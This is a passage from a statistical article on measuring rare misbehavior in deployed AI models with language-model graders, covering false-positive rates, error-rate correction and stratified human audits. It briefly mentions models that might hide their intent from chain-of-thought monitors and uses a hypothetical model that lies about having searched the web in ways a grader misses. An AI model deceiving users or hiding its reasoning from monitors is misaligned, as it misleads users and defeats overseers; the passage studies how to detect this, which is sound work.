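| 1,000 | 1,009 | 1,018 | 0.9% |

A false-positive rate of 50 per 100,000, or 0.05%, is far lower than graders achieve on most published tests, but it still makes a doubling look like a 15% rise. Someone who reads only the ratio would probably dismiss the change.

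The number of flags rises by 9 in every row, though. Subtracting one rate from the other cancels the false positives, and dividing cancels the sensitivity, but neither operation cancels both. A developer who reports raw counts should therefore give both the difference and the ratio. If the ratio matters most, it is worth giving up some sensitivity for fewer false positives, as Transluce did. A grader that caught only half of the cases but had a false-positive rate of 1 per 100,000 would show the doubling as a rise of 83%.

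In GPT-5.4, for example, the flag rate for harassment rose 13%, from 56.0 to 63.4 per 100,000. If the grader made no false positives, harassment itself rose 13%. If it had 90% sensitivity and wrongly flagged 50 of every 100,000 replies, the true rate more than doubled, from about 7 to 15 per 100,000. Williams and colleagues publish no error rates for the grader, so we can't tell from their counts which is closer to the truth. Steady false positives would also make rates look more stable than they are, which may have helped the forecast of no change.

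All of this assumes that the grader's error rates stay the same. Freezing the prompt cannot guarantee that, because error rates also depend on the text being graded, and a new model may write longer replies or phrase its doubts differently. If the false-positive rate rose from 50 to 60 per 100,000 while the behavior's rate stayed at 10, flags would rise by 17%, slightly more than they would for a real doubling with a steady grader. If sensitivity fell from 90% to 45% while the behavior doubled, the number of true flags would not change. Williams and colleagues note that their misalignment graders rely on the chain of thought, and that future models may reason less legibly, skip important steps or learn to hide their intent, which could lower sensitivity.

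### What agreement between two runs can show

The correlation of 0.91 compares the grader's output on simulated replies with the same grader's output on real ones. It is evidence that the simulation resembles the deployment, but very weak evidence that the flags are correct. If 20 graders flagged replies at random, regardless of the behavior, each at a different rate, such as 2 or 200 per 100,000, their forecasts would match production almost perfectly. The breakdown of the forecasting errors has the same limitation, because it separates the effects of environment and conversations while the grader stays the same on both sides.

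The results on direction are better evidence because random graders could not predict which rates would rise. The real graders must therefore respond to something that differs between models and appears in both simulation and production. That could be the misbehavior itself or a stylistic habit that the graders wrongly flag as misbehavior.

Trying a second grader helps a little. Sheahan and Carroll had GPT-5.4 grade replies from 15 models made by four companies, then repeated the comparison with o3 as the grader. Only 5 of the 105 pairs of models changed order. But both graders are OpenAI models, and Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that their grader may favor models from its own company.

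The raw counts do limit how high the grader's false-positive rate can be. In 14 of the 20 categories, the grader flagged fewer than 50 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies, so its false-positive rate there must be below roughly 0.05%. For self-harm it flagged 3.7 per 100,000, so the rate is at most about 0.004%, allowing for some sampling error. The best grader in *AICompanionBench* had a false-positive rate of 3%. The difference is good evidence that graders make far fewer false alarms on ordinary traffic than on difficult test sets, and it makes the order-of-magnitude argument much more credible for OpenAI's graders than for the one in the running example.

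A developer who knows the grader's sensitivity can also use the raw count to set an upper limit on the true rate. If the sensitivity is 90%, the limit is 3.7 divided by 0.9, or 4.1 cases of self-harm content per 100,000 replies, before sampling error. At a sensitivity of 20%, the limit is 18.5. The raw count gives no lower limit, because every flag could be false.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 3, 2026) lists deployment simulation as one of several methods the company uses, alongside fixed test sets, monitoring during training and internal use, and adversarial audits. Some outside scrutiny is also under way. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (November 13, 2026) describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations capture behaviors such as deception.

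For the rarest categories, a basic check on false positives would take little work. At 3.7 per 100,000, a sample of 700,000 replies contains about 26 self-harm flags, which one person could read in under an hour and a half at three minutes each. This would show how many of the flags are false, but not how many real cases the grader missed.

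## Correcting the count with the grader's measured error rates

A developer who knows the grader's error rates can correct the raw count by subtracting the expected number of false flags, then scaling up the remainder to account for missed cases. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. Epidemiologists call it the Rogan-Gladen estimator, and machine learning researchers call it adjusted count.

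Let $\pi$ be the prevalence, $s$ the sensitivity and $f$ the false-positive rate, as before, and let $r$ be the share of all conversations that the grader flags. Flags come from bad and innocent conversations, so

$$r = s\pi + f(1-\pi) = f + (s-f)\,\pi$$

Solving for the prevalence gives the estimator:

$$\hat\pi = \frac{r - f}{s - f}$$

In the running example, the grader flags 1.0089% of conversations. Subtracting the 1% false-positive rate leaves 0.0089%, and dividing by $s - f = 0.89$ gives the true rate of 0.01%. This denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags bad and innocent conversations equally often.

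The corrected estimate is exactly right only because the example has exactly the expected number of false flags. If each innocent conversation independently had a 1% chance of being flagged, the number of false flags in a million conversations would vary with a standard deviation of about 100. That variation alone gives the corrected estimate a standard error of 112 bad conversations, which is larger than the true count of 100.

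### Small errors in the false-positive rate

Developers rarely know the error rates exactly. With 10,089 flags and a sensitivity of 90%, the formula gives these results:

| Assumed false-positive rate | Estimated bad conversations per million |
|---|---|
| 0.90% | 1,222 |
| 0.99% | 212 |
| 1.00% | 100 |
| 1.01% | −12 |
| 1.10% | −1,025 |

Assuming a false positive rate of 0.9% instead of 1% makes the estimate about 12 times too high, and assuming 1.1% makes it negative. A mistake about sensitivity changes the estimate far less, since assuming 80% instead of 90% would give 113.

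To measure the false-positive rate, people could read 2,000 innocent conversations and count how many the grader had flagged. They would expect 20, and the measured rate would have a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.01 \times 0.99}{2{,}000}} = 0.22\%$$

That is 22 times the prevalence the developer is trying to estimate. People would have to read about 19 million innocent conversations to bring the margin of error down to half the prevalence, whereas a plain random audit needs only 154,000 conversations.

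### The variance of the corrected estimate

Three measured quantities go into the estimate, and each adds some error. The delta method approximates their combined effect by treating the formula as a straight line near the true values. If the grader reads $N$ conversations, and people label $m_0$ innocent and $m_1$ bad ones for calibration, the variance is approximately

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\pi) \approx \frac{1}{(s-f)^2}\left[\frac{r(1-r)}{N} + (1-\pi)^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{m_0} + \pi^2\,\frac{s(1-s)}{m_1}\right]$$

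Suppose the calibration set has 1,900 innocent conversations and 100 bad ones. In the running example, the three terms then contribute as follows:

| Source of error | Standard error it adds, as a multiple of the true rate |
|---|---|
| Chance variation in the number of flags | 1.1 |
| Measuring the false-positive rate | 25.6 |
| Measuring the sensitivity | 0.03 |

When misbehavior is rare, $\pi^2$ is close to 0 and $(1-\pi)^2$ is close to 1, so nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate. The corrected estimate is still about four times closer to the truth, on average, than the raw flag rate, which is off by one percentage point. But the developer would do better to use the same 2,000 audits on a random sample.

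Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the condition under which the correction beats human labels alone. They assume that the grader reads an unlimited number of units and that people label a large random sample. The correction then has the lower variance if

$$\pi(1-\pi) \ge \frac{(1-\pi)\,f(1-f) + \pi\,s(1-s)}{(s-f)^2}$$

In the running example, the left side is 0.0001 and the right side is 0.0125, so the correction has 125 times the variance. For a rare behavior, the condition simplifies to roughly $f \le s(2s-1)\pi$. A grader with 90% sensitivity would need a false-positive rate below about 0.007% to meet it, and a grader with sensitivity under 50% could not meet it even with no false positives.

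The correction works much better for common behaviors. If 5% of conversations were bad, a random sample of 2,000 would contain about 100 bad and 1,900 innocent ones. The same grader would give an estimate of 5% plus or minus 0.6 percentage points, compared with plus or minus 1.0 from the human labels alone.

### The Lang-Reiczigel interval and negative estimates

An interval built directly from this variance has the same weakness as the Wald interval. If the grader makes no errors on a small calibration set, the estimated variance of its error rates is zero. In 2014 Zsolt Lang and Jenő Reiczigel proposed an adjusted interval for estimates of animal disease, and Lee and colleagues use it for language-model judges. For a 95% interval, it adds about two flagged and two unflagged units to the main count. It also adds one correct and one incorrect verdict to each half of the calibration set. It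 then shifts the center slightly to allow for these additions and cuts off anything below 0% or above 100%.

Suppose the grader wrongly flags 19 of the 1,900 innocent calibration conversations and catches 90 of the 100 bad ones, exactly matching its true error rates. The interval then runs from −0.57% to 0.47%, or from 0 to 0.47% after cutting off the negative part. If humans instead labeled a random sample of 2,000 conversations and found no bad ones, the Clopper-Pearson upper limit would be 0.18%. The developer has therefore used a million grader labels and 2,000 human labels to get a weaker bound than 2,000 human labels could have given alone.

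Cutting the interval off at zero does not reduce its coverage, because the true rate can't be negative. Cutting the estimate off at zero, however, biases it upward. In this example, a little under half of all calibration sets would produce a negative estimate. If the developer replaced those with zero, they would no longer fully offset the overestimates, and the average estimate would be about 0.11%, or 11 times the true rate. Someone who plans to average monthly estimates should therefore keep the negative ones. Readers could also mistake a reported rate of zero for evidence that the behavior never occurs, when it only means that the measured false-positive rate happened to exceed the flag rate.

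The same problem would arise if someone used a false-positive rate measured on a benchmark. GPT-5.4's flag rate for self-harm content is 3.7 per 100,000 replies, so subtracting a false-positive rate of even 0.01% (10 per 100,000) would make the corrected rate negative.

### Tests on language-model judges

Most experiments with this correction measure how often a model answers correctly or wins a comparison, and both are much more common than misbehavior. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that recognizes 90% of correct answers and wrongly accepts 30% of incorrect ones. They used 1,000 test answers and 200 calibration labels, and varied the true share of correct answers from 0 to 100% in five-point steps, with 10,000 repetitions at each value. The interval around the raw score almost never contained the true share, except at a few values. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of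 the time at every value.

They also tried real votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose the better of two anonymous replies. GPT-4.1-mini judged the same pairs, and a random 10% of the human votes served as the calibration set. The corrected intervals for six models contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of repeated splits, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. None of the seven judges tested on this data was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to improve on one from the human votes alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark, AlpacaEval.

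In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) got much wider intervals from newer Chatbot Arena data. They compared Claude Opus 4 with three other models, using 414 to 494 votes per pair and a tenth of them for calibration. The Rogan-Gladen 90% intervals always contained the true win rate, but they were 76 to 96 points wide, so they ruled out little. The judges were weak, with J between 0.14 and 0.46, and dividing by such a small J magnifies every error in the numerator. The tuned form of prediction-powered inference, which corrects the grader's average error without estimating sensitivity, gave intervals 27 to 30 points wide.

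Lee and colleagues suggest narrowing the interval by choosing how many calibration labels to spend on each class. People first label a small pilot set, for example ten units of each class, to get rough error rates. They then split the rest of the budget so that

$$\frac{m_0}{m_1} \approx \left(\frac{1}{r} - 1\right)\sqrt{\frac{f}{1-s}}$$

For the running example, this rule calls for auditing 1,938 innocent conversations and 62 bad ones. The rule uses the flag rate in place of the prevalence, which is 100 times lower here. Minimizing the variance directly would assign less than one audit to bad conversations, but the standard error is about 25 times the true rate either way.

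Finding the bad conversations is a bigger obstacle. If one conversation in 10,000 is bad, people would have to read about 100,000 random conversations to find ten for the pilot, and 620,000 to find 62. They can't draw the bad conversations from those the grader flagged, because the grader would have caught all of them and its sensitivity would appear to be 100%. Invented or deliberately provoked examples are easier to get, but they may also be easier for the grader to recognize than the misbehavior in real traffic.

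### A benchmark that uses the correction

*AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) applies adjusted count to 17 language models to estimate how often they express authoritarian attitudes. In one of its tests, a model discusses a survey statement at length, and three language models judge whether it agrees with the statement. A response counts as authoritarian only if all three judges classify it that way. On 200 responses that the researchers labeled by hand, this panel had a sensitivity of 38% and a false-positive rate of 3%.

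The denominator is therefore 0.35, and each additional percentage point in the flag rate adds almost three points to the estimate. The corrected rate is 79% for the Russian model GigaChat (95% interval 52% to 100%) and 52% for EuroLLM (33% to 100%). Einwiller and colleagues resampled both the hand-labeled responses and the models' answers to calculate these intervals, so their width reflects how little a judge with 38% sensitivity can establish.

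Another of their tests uses 1,000 realistic requests for text about political issues. Authoritarian responses are rare here, with estimates of a few percent or less for most models and a maximum of 7.7%. The team trained a judge on 80% of 296 hand-labeled responses, which left about 59 for testing it. They report a sensitivity of 58% and a false-positive rate of 0.00. A false-positive rate of 0.4% would also round to 0.00, and it would reduce a corrected estimate of 1.0% to 0.3%. Fifty-nine responses are too few to distinguish 0.4% from zero. Resampling doesn't fully solve this problem, because if the judge wrongly flags a type of non-authoritarian response that is missing from the labeled set, that type will also be missing from every resample.

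*AuAu* also applies one pair of error rates to all 17 models, which saves a lot of labeling. The main dispute about this method is whether that is safe.

### Reusing error rates for another model

Lee and colleagues argue that being able to reuse the measured error rates on new data is a strength of the Rogan-Gladen estimator. They assume judge invariance, which means that the judge's chance of flagging a unit depends only on whether the unit is really positive. Sensitivity and the false-positive rate are then the same in the calibration set and the new data, so the correction remains valid when the prevalence changes. In their simulations, half of the test answers were correct, while the share in the calibration set ranged from 25% to 75%. The Rogan-Gladen estimate stayed unbiased, unlike the alternatives they tested.

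They expect invariance because researchers usually run the same judge with the same prompt on both datasets. They acknowledge that length, style or type of prompt might still affect the judge's errors, and suggest measuring error rates separately for groups such as short and long responses. This helps only if the researcher knows which features matter and has enough labels in every group.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when the same judge error rates are used for two models. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, received each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and judged whether it led to the correct one. Fiedler checked their verdicts against the benchmark's answer key. He measured each judge's error rates on Qwen's answers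 to a third of the questions and applied them to both models on the rest, as a company might when testing a new model against an existing one. For comparison, he also measured separate error rates for each model.

The table shows Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with 95% intervals for the corrected differences:

| Subject and judge | True | Raw | Shared error rates | Separate error rates |
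|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| Math, Gemma 4 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) | −0.8 (−8.6 to +7.2) |
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |

In biology, Gemma 3 was better than Qwen, but correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put it 22 or 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. The grader, Mistral Large, had marked 99% of Qwen's correct biology answers as correct, but only 75% of Gemma 3's. Measuring error rates separately for each model removed the false conclusion that Qwen was better, but the intervals became too wide to show which model was better.

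When the grader has the same error rates on two models, the correction divides the raw difference between the models' rates by J. This can widen the difference but not change its sign, so if the raw comparison ranks the models in the wrong order, the corrected comparison will too, by a larger margin.

Fiedler also derives the bias in a single model's estimate. If the grader's true error rates on the new model are $s_{\text{new}}$ and $f_{\text{new}}$, and the developer uses the old values, the estimate is off by

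$$\frac{\pi\,(s_{\text{new}} - s_{\text{old}}) + (1-\pi)(f_{\text{new}} - f_{\text{old}})}{s_{\text{old}} - f_{\text{old}}}$$

Most answers in the MMLU-Pro study were correct, so a change in sensitivity affected the corrected estimate more than an equal change in the false-positive rate. But when the misbehavior rate is about 1 in 10,000, a one-point change in the false-positive rate affects the estimate about 10,000 times as much as a one-point change in sensitivity.

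Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, along with the difference in J between models and an interval for that difference. A large difference is a good reason not to use the same error rates for both models, and in biology the difference was large enough to show the problem clearly. A small difference is only weak evidence that sharing error rates is safe, because in math the intervals for the difference included zero and the shared correction still produced a wrong answer with high apparent certainty.

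These checks are far too lenient for rare behaviors. The grader in the running example has a J of 0.89, higher than any in Fiedler's study, but its corrected estimate is still useless. If its false-positive rate on a new model were 1.1% instead of 1%, J would change by only 0.001, but the estimated prevalence would be 12 times too high. Measuring the new rate to within 0.01 percentage points would take about 3.8 million innocent conversations.

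Some direct evidence also suggests that a grader's error rates vary between the models it grades. When Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini compare Claude Opus 4 with other models, the grader's false-positive rate was 26% against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 50% against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 56% against Qwen3-235B. Each figure is based on only about 20 to 25 votes, so part of the spread is probably due to chance. Fiedler's biology results are stronger evidence because the 95% interval for the 24-point gap in Mistral Large's sensitivity is 18 to 31 points.

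### Fixed error rates or a fixed calibration curve

Some methods assume that a different property of the grader stays constant. In Wu and Resnick's Calibrate-Extrapolate framework, researchers first use human labels to learn how scores relate to the truth in a base dataset, then carry part of that relationship over to a new, unlabeled dataset.

Analysts can assume that the distribution of scores among bad units stays fixed, and likewise among innocent ones. For a binary grader, which only flags or doesn't flag, this means fixed sensitivity and a fixed false-positive rate, as in Rogan-Gladen. Alternatively, they can assume that the calibration curve, the share of units at each score that are really bad, stays fixed. For a binary grader, this means fixed precision and a fixed share of bad units among those it did not flag. If the prevalence changes, the two assumptions generally can't both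 hold, because precision depends on prevalence.

Wu and Resnick link the choice between assuming fixed error rates and assuming a fixed calibration curve to the direction of causation. A disease causes symptoms, so patients with the disease should have much the same test results however many of them there are, and fixed error rates are a reasonable assumption. On social media, the words in a comment cause readers to find it toxic, which fits a fixed calibration curve better. Even then, the curve can shift if the mix of comments at a given score changes.

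Their simulations show how much a wrong choice can matter. They built datasets of each kind, with a strong and a weak classifier, and estimated the rate in new data under both assumptions:

| Simulated data | True rate | Fixed score distributions | Fixed calibration curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label causes text, strong classifier | 60.0% | 60.2% | 52.6% |
| Label causes text, weak classifier | 60.0% | 60.5% | 23.9% |
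| Text causes label, strong classifier | 59.7% | 63.1% | 58.2% |
| Text causes label, weak classifier | 33.4% | 98.0% | 33.3% |

In the first two cases, the rate had been 20% in the base data. With a weak classifier, the fixed curve missed most of the rise to 60%. In the last case, the rate had barely moved from 31%, but the estimate was 98% because assuming fixed score distributions made a change in the scores look like a change in the rate.

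The same disagreement appeared in Wu and Resnick's study of toxic comments on Reddit, Twitter and YouTube. They collected labels once, for comments from August 2021, and extrapolated to every week of 2022. The gap between the estimates under the two assumptions was much larger than the sampling error, and toward the end of the year the choice of assumption changed whether Twitter or Reddit appeared more toxic. In May 2022 the classifier, Google's Perspective API, began giving many comments much lower scores. Wu and Resnick fitted a new calibration curve for the changed version using the same labeled comments. The estimates that assumed fixed score distributions still fell sharply, while those based on the calibration curve stayed fairly steady. Real toxicity is unlikely to have dropped that same week, so this favors the calibration curve for their data.

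### When a new model misbehaves differently

Neither assumption is safe after a model update. Suppose the misbehavior in the running example is lying about having searched the web. The old model usually says that it has searched, and the grader catches 90% of these lies. The new model lies twice as often but usually only implies a search, writing "recent reports indicate" and adding invented details. The grader catches only 45% of these cases.

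There are now 200 bad conversations, of which the grader flags 90, the same number as before. The developer applies the old error rates, gets an estimate of 99, and concludes that nothing has changed. The table compares this case with two simpler ones, using the error rates and calibration curve measured on the old model:

| What happens with the new model | Bad conversations | Estimate with fixed error rates | Estimate with fixed calibration curve |
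|---|---|---|---|
| Lies double, same style | 200 | 200 | 101 |
| Lies double, grader catches only 45% | 200 | 99 | 100 |
| Lies unchanged, false-positive rate rises to 1.1% | 100 | about 1,220 | 109 |

A harmless change of style could produce the last row. If the new model often uses "I looked into this" to mean "I thought about this", the grader may mistake some of these replies for false claims of a search. One extra false flag per 1,000 innocent conversations is enough to make lying appear to increase twelvefold.

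When the behavior is rare and the grader has many false positives, the fixed calibration curve is more stable only because its estimate barely responds to additional flags and stays close to the old one. On the old model, 0.9% of flags were correct, so 1,000 additional flags raise the estimate by about nine cases.

Comparing two graders can expose some of these failures. Wu and Resnick suggest calibrating both on the same labels and checking which assumption makes their estimates for the new data agree. However, if both graders are language models, they may well miss the same unfamiliar style of lying, and their estimates would then agree but be wrong.

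Fresh human labels from the new model's traffic are a better check, particularly if people find the bad cases without relying on the grader's flags. A few dozen such cases would be enough to detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 45%. But 2,000 audits would be far too few to detect a rise in the false-positive rate from 1% to 1.1%. For a single dataset with few positives, Wu and Resnick recommend using the classifier to choose which units people label. This avoids carrying over error rates from older data.

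## Using the grader only to choose what people review

Error-rate correction uses the grader's labels in the estimate, so a small change in the grader's false-positive rate can shift the estimate by more than the true rate of a rare behavior. A developer can instead use the grader's scores only to choose which conversations people read, and compute the rate from the human verdicts alone. A bad grader makes this estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

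### Weighting by the chance of selection

Suppose the developer selects conversation $i$ for human audit with a known chance $q_i$, called its inclusion probability, and sets that chance higher where the grader's score is higher. The audited sample then contains far too much misbehavior to represent the traffic. Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published the standard way to undo this in 1952. Let $y_i$ be 1 if the reader finds misbehavior and 0 otherwise, and let $A$ be the set of audited conversations. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator divides each verdict by its inclusion probability:

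$$\hat\pi = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\in A}\frac{y_i}{q_i}$$

A bad conversation with a one in ten chance of selection counts as ten when it is selected and as zero when it isn't, so on average it counts as one. The same is true of every bad conversation, whatever score the grader gave it, so on average the estimate equals the true rate. This holds even if the grader is inaccurate, as long as the reviewers' verdicts are correct, the selection probabilities $q_i$ are recorded accurately, and every $q_i$ is above zero.

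Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, tested this approach with an unreliable signal, the confidence that language models report in their own exam answers. All eight models were overconfident on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark with images, one of them by 60 percentage points. On MMLU-Pro, the researchers grouped GPT-5.5's answers by stated confidence and simulated each audit design 5,000 times. The estimates still averaged very close to the model's true accuracy of 80.5%. Error-rate correction did much worse. Even under idealized assumptions, it needed fewer human labels than a plain random audit for only 6 of 56 model-judge pairs on MMLU-Pro, and for none on MMMU-Pro.

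### A single cut between flagged and unflagged traffic

The simplest design is stratified sampling, in which the developer divides the traffic into groups called strata and draws a random sample from each. If stratum $h$ has $N_h$ conversations and people read $n_h$ of them, every conversation in it has an inclusion probability of $n_h/N_h$. The estimator then becomes an average of the observed rates $\hat p_h$, weighted by size:

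$$\hat\pi = \sum_h \frac{N_h}{N}\,\hat p_h$$

In the running example, the grader flags 10,089 conversations, 90 of them bad, and leaves 989,911 unflagged, 10 of them bad. Suppose people read 1,000 from each group.

Reviewers will find about nine cases among the flagged conversations they read. Each represents roughly ten cases in this stratum, so the estimate for the stratum is about 90, give or take 30. If they find exactly nine, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 42 to 172. A plain random sample of 2,000 conversations usually can't show that the behavior occurs at all.

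The unflagged stratum is much less informative. In 99% of audits, people will find no cases there, and by the rule of three, the rate could still be up to 0.3%, or about 3,000 missed cases. In the other 1%, they will nearly always find a single case, which counts as 990 and raises the estimate from about 90 to about 1,080. The method is unbiased only because these rare overestimates balance the usual small underestimate.

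Across all possible samples, this design's standard error is 103 conversations, compared with 223 for a random sample of the same size, but its upper limit is higher. If people read 2,000 random conversations and found nothing bad, the upper limit on the total would be about 1,500 bad conversations, half of what this design still allows in the unflagged traffic alone. A developer who mainly wants to rule out a high rate may therefore prefer the random sample. To lower the limit on missed cases to 100, people would have to read about 30,000 unflagged conversations and find nothing bad.

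### Neyman allocation

The best way to divide the audits depends on the variance of the stratified estimate,

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\pi) = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_h N_h^2\left(1-\frac{n_h}{N_h}\right)\frac{S_h^2}{n_h}$$

where $S_h$ is the standard deviation of the verdicts within stratum $h$, about $\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$ for a true rate of $p_h$. Jerzy Neyman showed in 1934 that, for a total of $n$ audits, this variance is smallest when

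$$n_h = n\,\frac{N_h S_h}{\sum_k N_k S_k}$$

For a rare behavior, $N_h S_h$ is close to $\sqrt{N_h K_h}$, where $K_h$ is the number of bad conversations in the stratum. This is about 950 for the flagged stratum and 3,150 for the unflagged one, so Neyman allocation assigns 77% of the audits to unflagged traffic. Those audits will almost certainly find nothing, but the stratum is so large that finding a single bad conversation there would change the estimate by hundreds.

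| Division of 2,000 audits | Flagged | Unflagged | Standard error (true count: 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to size | 20 | 1,980 | 222 |
| Equal | 1,000 | 1,000 | 103 |
| Neyman | 463 | 1,537 | 91 |

Neyman allocation is as precise as a random sample of about 12,000. An equal split across strata does nearly as well, but allocation in proportion to stratum size is barely more precise than a random sample with the same number of reviews.

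Choi and colleagues found a different ranking. With 200 labels, the typical error of their estimates was 4.6 percentage points for an equal split, 2.5 for proportional allocation and 2.4 for Neyman allocation. GPT-5.5 got about one answer in five wrong, and most of its answers fell into a few large confidence groups, so an equal split wasted labels on groups too small to affect the estimate much. Results for common errors are therefore a poor guide to how audits should be divided when the behavior is rare.

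These figures are for audits that all take the same amount of time. If reading a conversation in stratum $h$ takes time $c_h$, the best allocation is proportional to $N_hS_h/\sqrt{c_h}$, as Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026) note in *TS-Neyman*. If flagged conversations took four times as long to read as the others, the ratio of flagged to other audits would be half what it is with equal reading times.

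### Finer strata

A single cut treats a conversation that narrowly escaped a flag like one about a cake recipe. The scores may be able to separate them. Suppose the 50,000 highest-scoring unflagged conversations contain nine of the ten missed cases. Neyman allocation over three strata would then be:

| Stratum | Conversations | Bad | Audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,089 | 90 | 733 |
| Unflagged, higher scores | 50,000 | 9 | 518 |
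| Unflagged, lower scores | 939,911 | 1 | 749 |

The standard error falls from 91 to 57. A random audit would need about 30,000 conversations to match that. This gain is much larger than the gain from replacing an equal split with Neyman allocation.

If the developer is wrong about the scores, and the ten missed cases are spread evenly over the unflagged traffic, the same allocation has a standard error of 114. The estimate is still unbiased and more precise than one from a random sample. But using a bad enough grader can be worse than ignoring it. If the grader flagged 1% of conversations at random and the developer split the audits equally between flagged and unflagged conversations, the standard error would be 313, compared with 223 from ignoring the grader.

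Finer strata don't solve the problem of missed cases either. The standard error of 57 is correct only if there is just one bad conversation among the 939,911 with low scores. Finding no positives in 749 audits can't establish that, because the result is also consistent with as many as about 3,800 bad conversations. An ordinary normal interval would not reflect this uncertainty, because a stratum with no positives in its audit sample adds nothing to the estimated variance.

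### Why auditing only the flags cannot measure sensitivity

If people used all 2,000 audits on flagged items, the estimated number of cases among them would have a standard error of only 19. Reporting that number as the total would usually be closer to the truth than the estimates from any of the designs above, since this grader misses only ten cases. But because nobody would review the unflagged items, the audit would produce the same data if the grader missed 900.

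Medical researchers call the resulting error "verification bias." *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that when only patients with a positive test get the definitive examination, the study overestimates the test's sensitivity and underestimates its specificity.

Examining a few patients with negative results is enough for a correction, but the correction can be very unstable. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical example with 500 patients. A scan looks abnormal in 100 of them, and 75 of those have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among the biopsied patients, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. Weighting the biopsied patients to represent their whole group, as Horvitz-Thompson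 does, gives an estimated 67 cancers with abnormal scans and 50 with normal ones, which lowers the sensitivity to 57%.

The corrected sensitivity would have been 87% if the 40 biopsies had found one cancer instead of five, and 100% if they had found none. Cronin and Vickers also found a published study in which a test for the virus that causes cervical cancer had a corrected sensitivity of 100%. There were no false negatives among the women who had the definitive examination, and Cronin and Vickers calculate that one would have cut the sensitivity to 70%.

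The estimates vary even more when misbehavior is rare. In the running example, the grader's true sensitivity is 90%. With Neyman allocation and a single cut, 98.5% of audits find no missed cases, so the estimated sensitivity is 100%. If people find one missed case, it counts as 644, and the estimate drops to about 12%. A developer can therefore estimate the number of flagged cases fairly well from 2,000 audits but learns very little about the grader's sensitivity.

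People should also read flagged and unflagged conversations with the same care, ideally without knowing which is which. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that checking positive results against a better standard than negative ones inflates both sensitivity and specificity. People review unflagged conversations to find misbehavior the grader missed, and a reader who skims them would miss some of it too.

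### Choosing strata and allocations in practice

Neyman's formula requires knowing the rate in each stratum, which is what the audit is meant to estimate. Some of the most detailed advice on working around this problem comes from content moderation, where the rates are much higher.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy" of their automated moderation. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, argue that platforms should report precision and sensitivity, and they looked for a way to estimate sensitivity with few labels. They built a keyword filter and ran it on 1.7 million comments from news sites. The filter was nearly 95% accurate but caught only a third of the toxic comments, and 4.1% of the comments it let through were toxic. They then simulated how many labels it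 would take to estimate that 4.1% to within a fifth of its value. They tested designs that stratified the comments by scores from RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. The best design needed up to half as many labels as random sampling, while the worst saved none.

They also labeled personal attacks in six Reddit forums, where 1.5% to 7.0% of visible comments contained one. They calculate that stratifying would cut the number of labels needed by 15% to 42%, even though they had trained the classifier on a different forum.

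Wei and colleagues recommend quantile strata, which hold equal numbers of comments. These worked well at a rate of 4.1% but are a poor choice at one in 10,000. In the running example, with the scores assumed above, the top eighth of the traffic would contain 125,000 conversations, including 99 of the 100 bad ones. Eight such strata would give a standard error of 99, larger than with a single cut between flagged and unflagged conversations. The cuts need to be close together at the top of the score range, where the rate changes fastest.

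The team also recommends a pilot sample. People label a fixed number of comments in each stratum, 50 in the Reddit study, and the researchers use the results to allocate the remaining labels. They add one imaginary positive and one imaginary negative to each stratum so that none appears to have zero variance. When misbehavior is rare, the pilot usually finds none. In the running example, 50 audits each of flagged and unflagged conversations would find no misbehavior about 64% of the time. The two strata would then appear to have the same rate, and Neyman's formula would assign 99% of the audits to the unflagged traffic, as if there were no grader.

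Without the imaginary cases, a sparse pilot can do even more harm, because a stratum where it finds no positives seems to need no further audits. Morikawa and colleagues simulated a model whose error rate ranged from 2% to 35% across five strata. Allocation rules that used early variance estimates without adjustment had a mean squared error 4 to 79 times that of the ideal allocation.

Their own method, TS-Neyman, chooses one audit at a time. If people have already read $n_h$ conversations in a stratum, one more reduces the variance by an amount proportional to

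$$\frac{N_h^2S_h^2}{n_h(n_h+1)}$$

Since $S_h^2$ is unknown, the algorithm draws a value for each stratum from a Bayesian posterior, then picks the stratum where the reduction would be largest. The posterior for a stratum with few audits is wide, so the algorithm still picks that stratum sometimes. In the simulation, the mean squared error stayed within about 15% of the ideal. On real comments grouped by a classifier's confidence, it stayed within 8%, while an equal split was up to 21% above the ideal.

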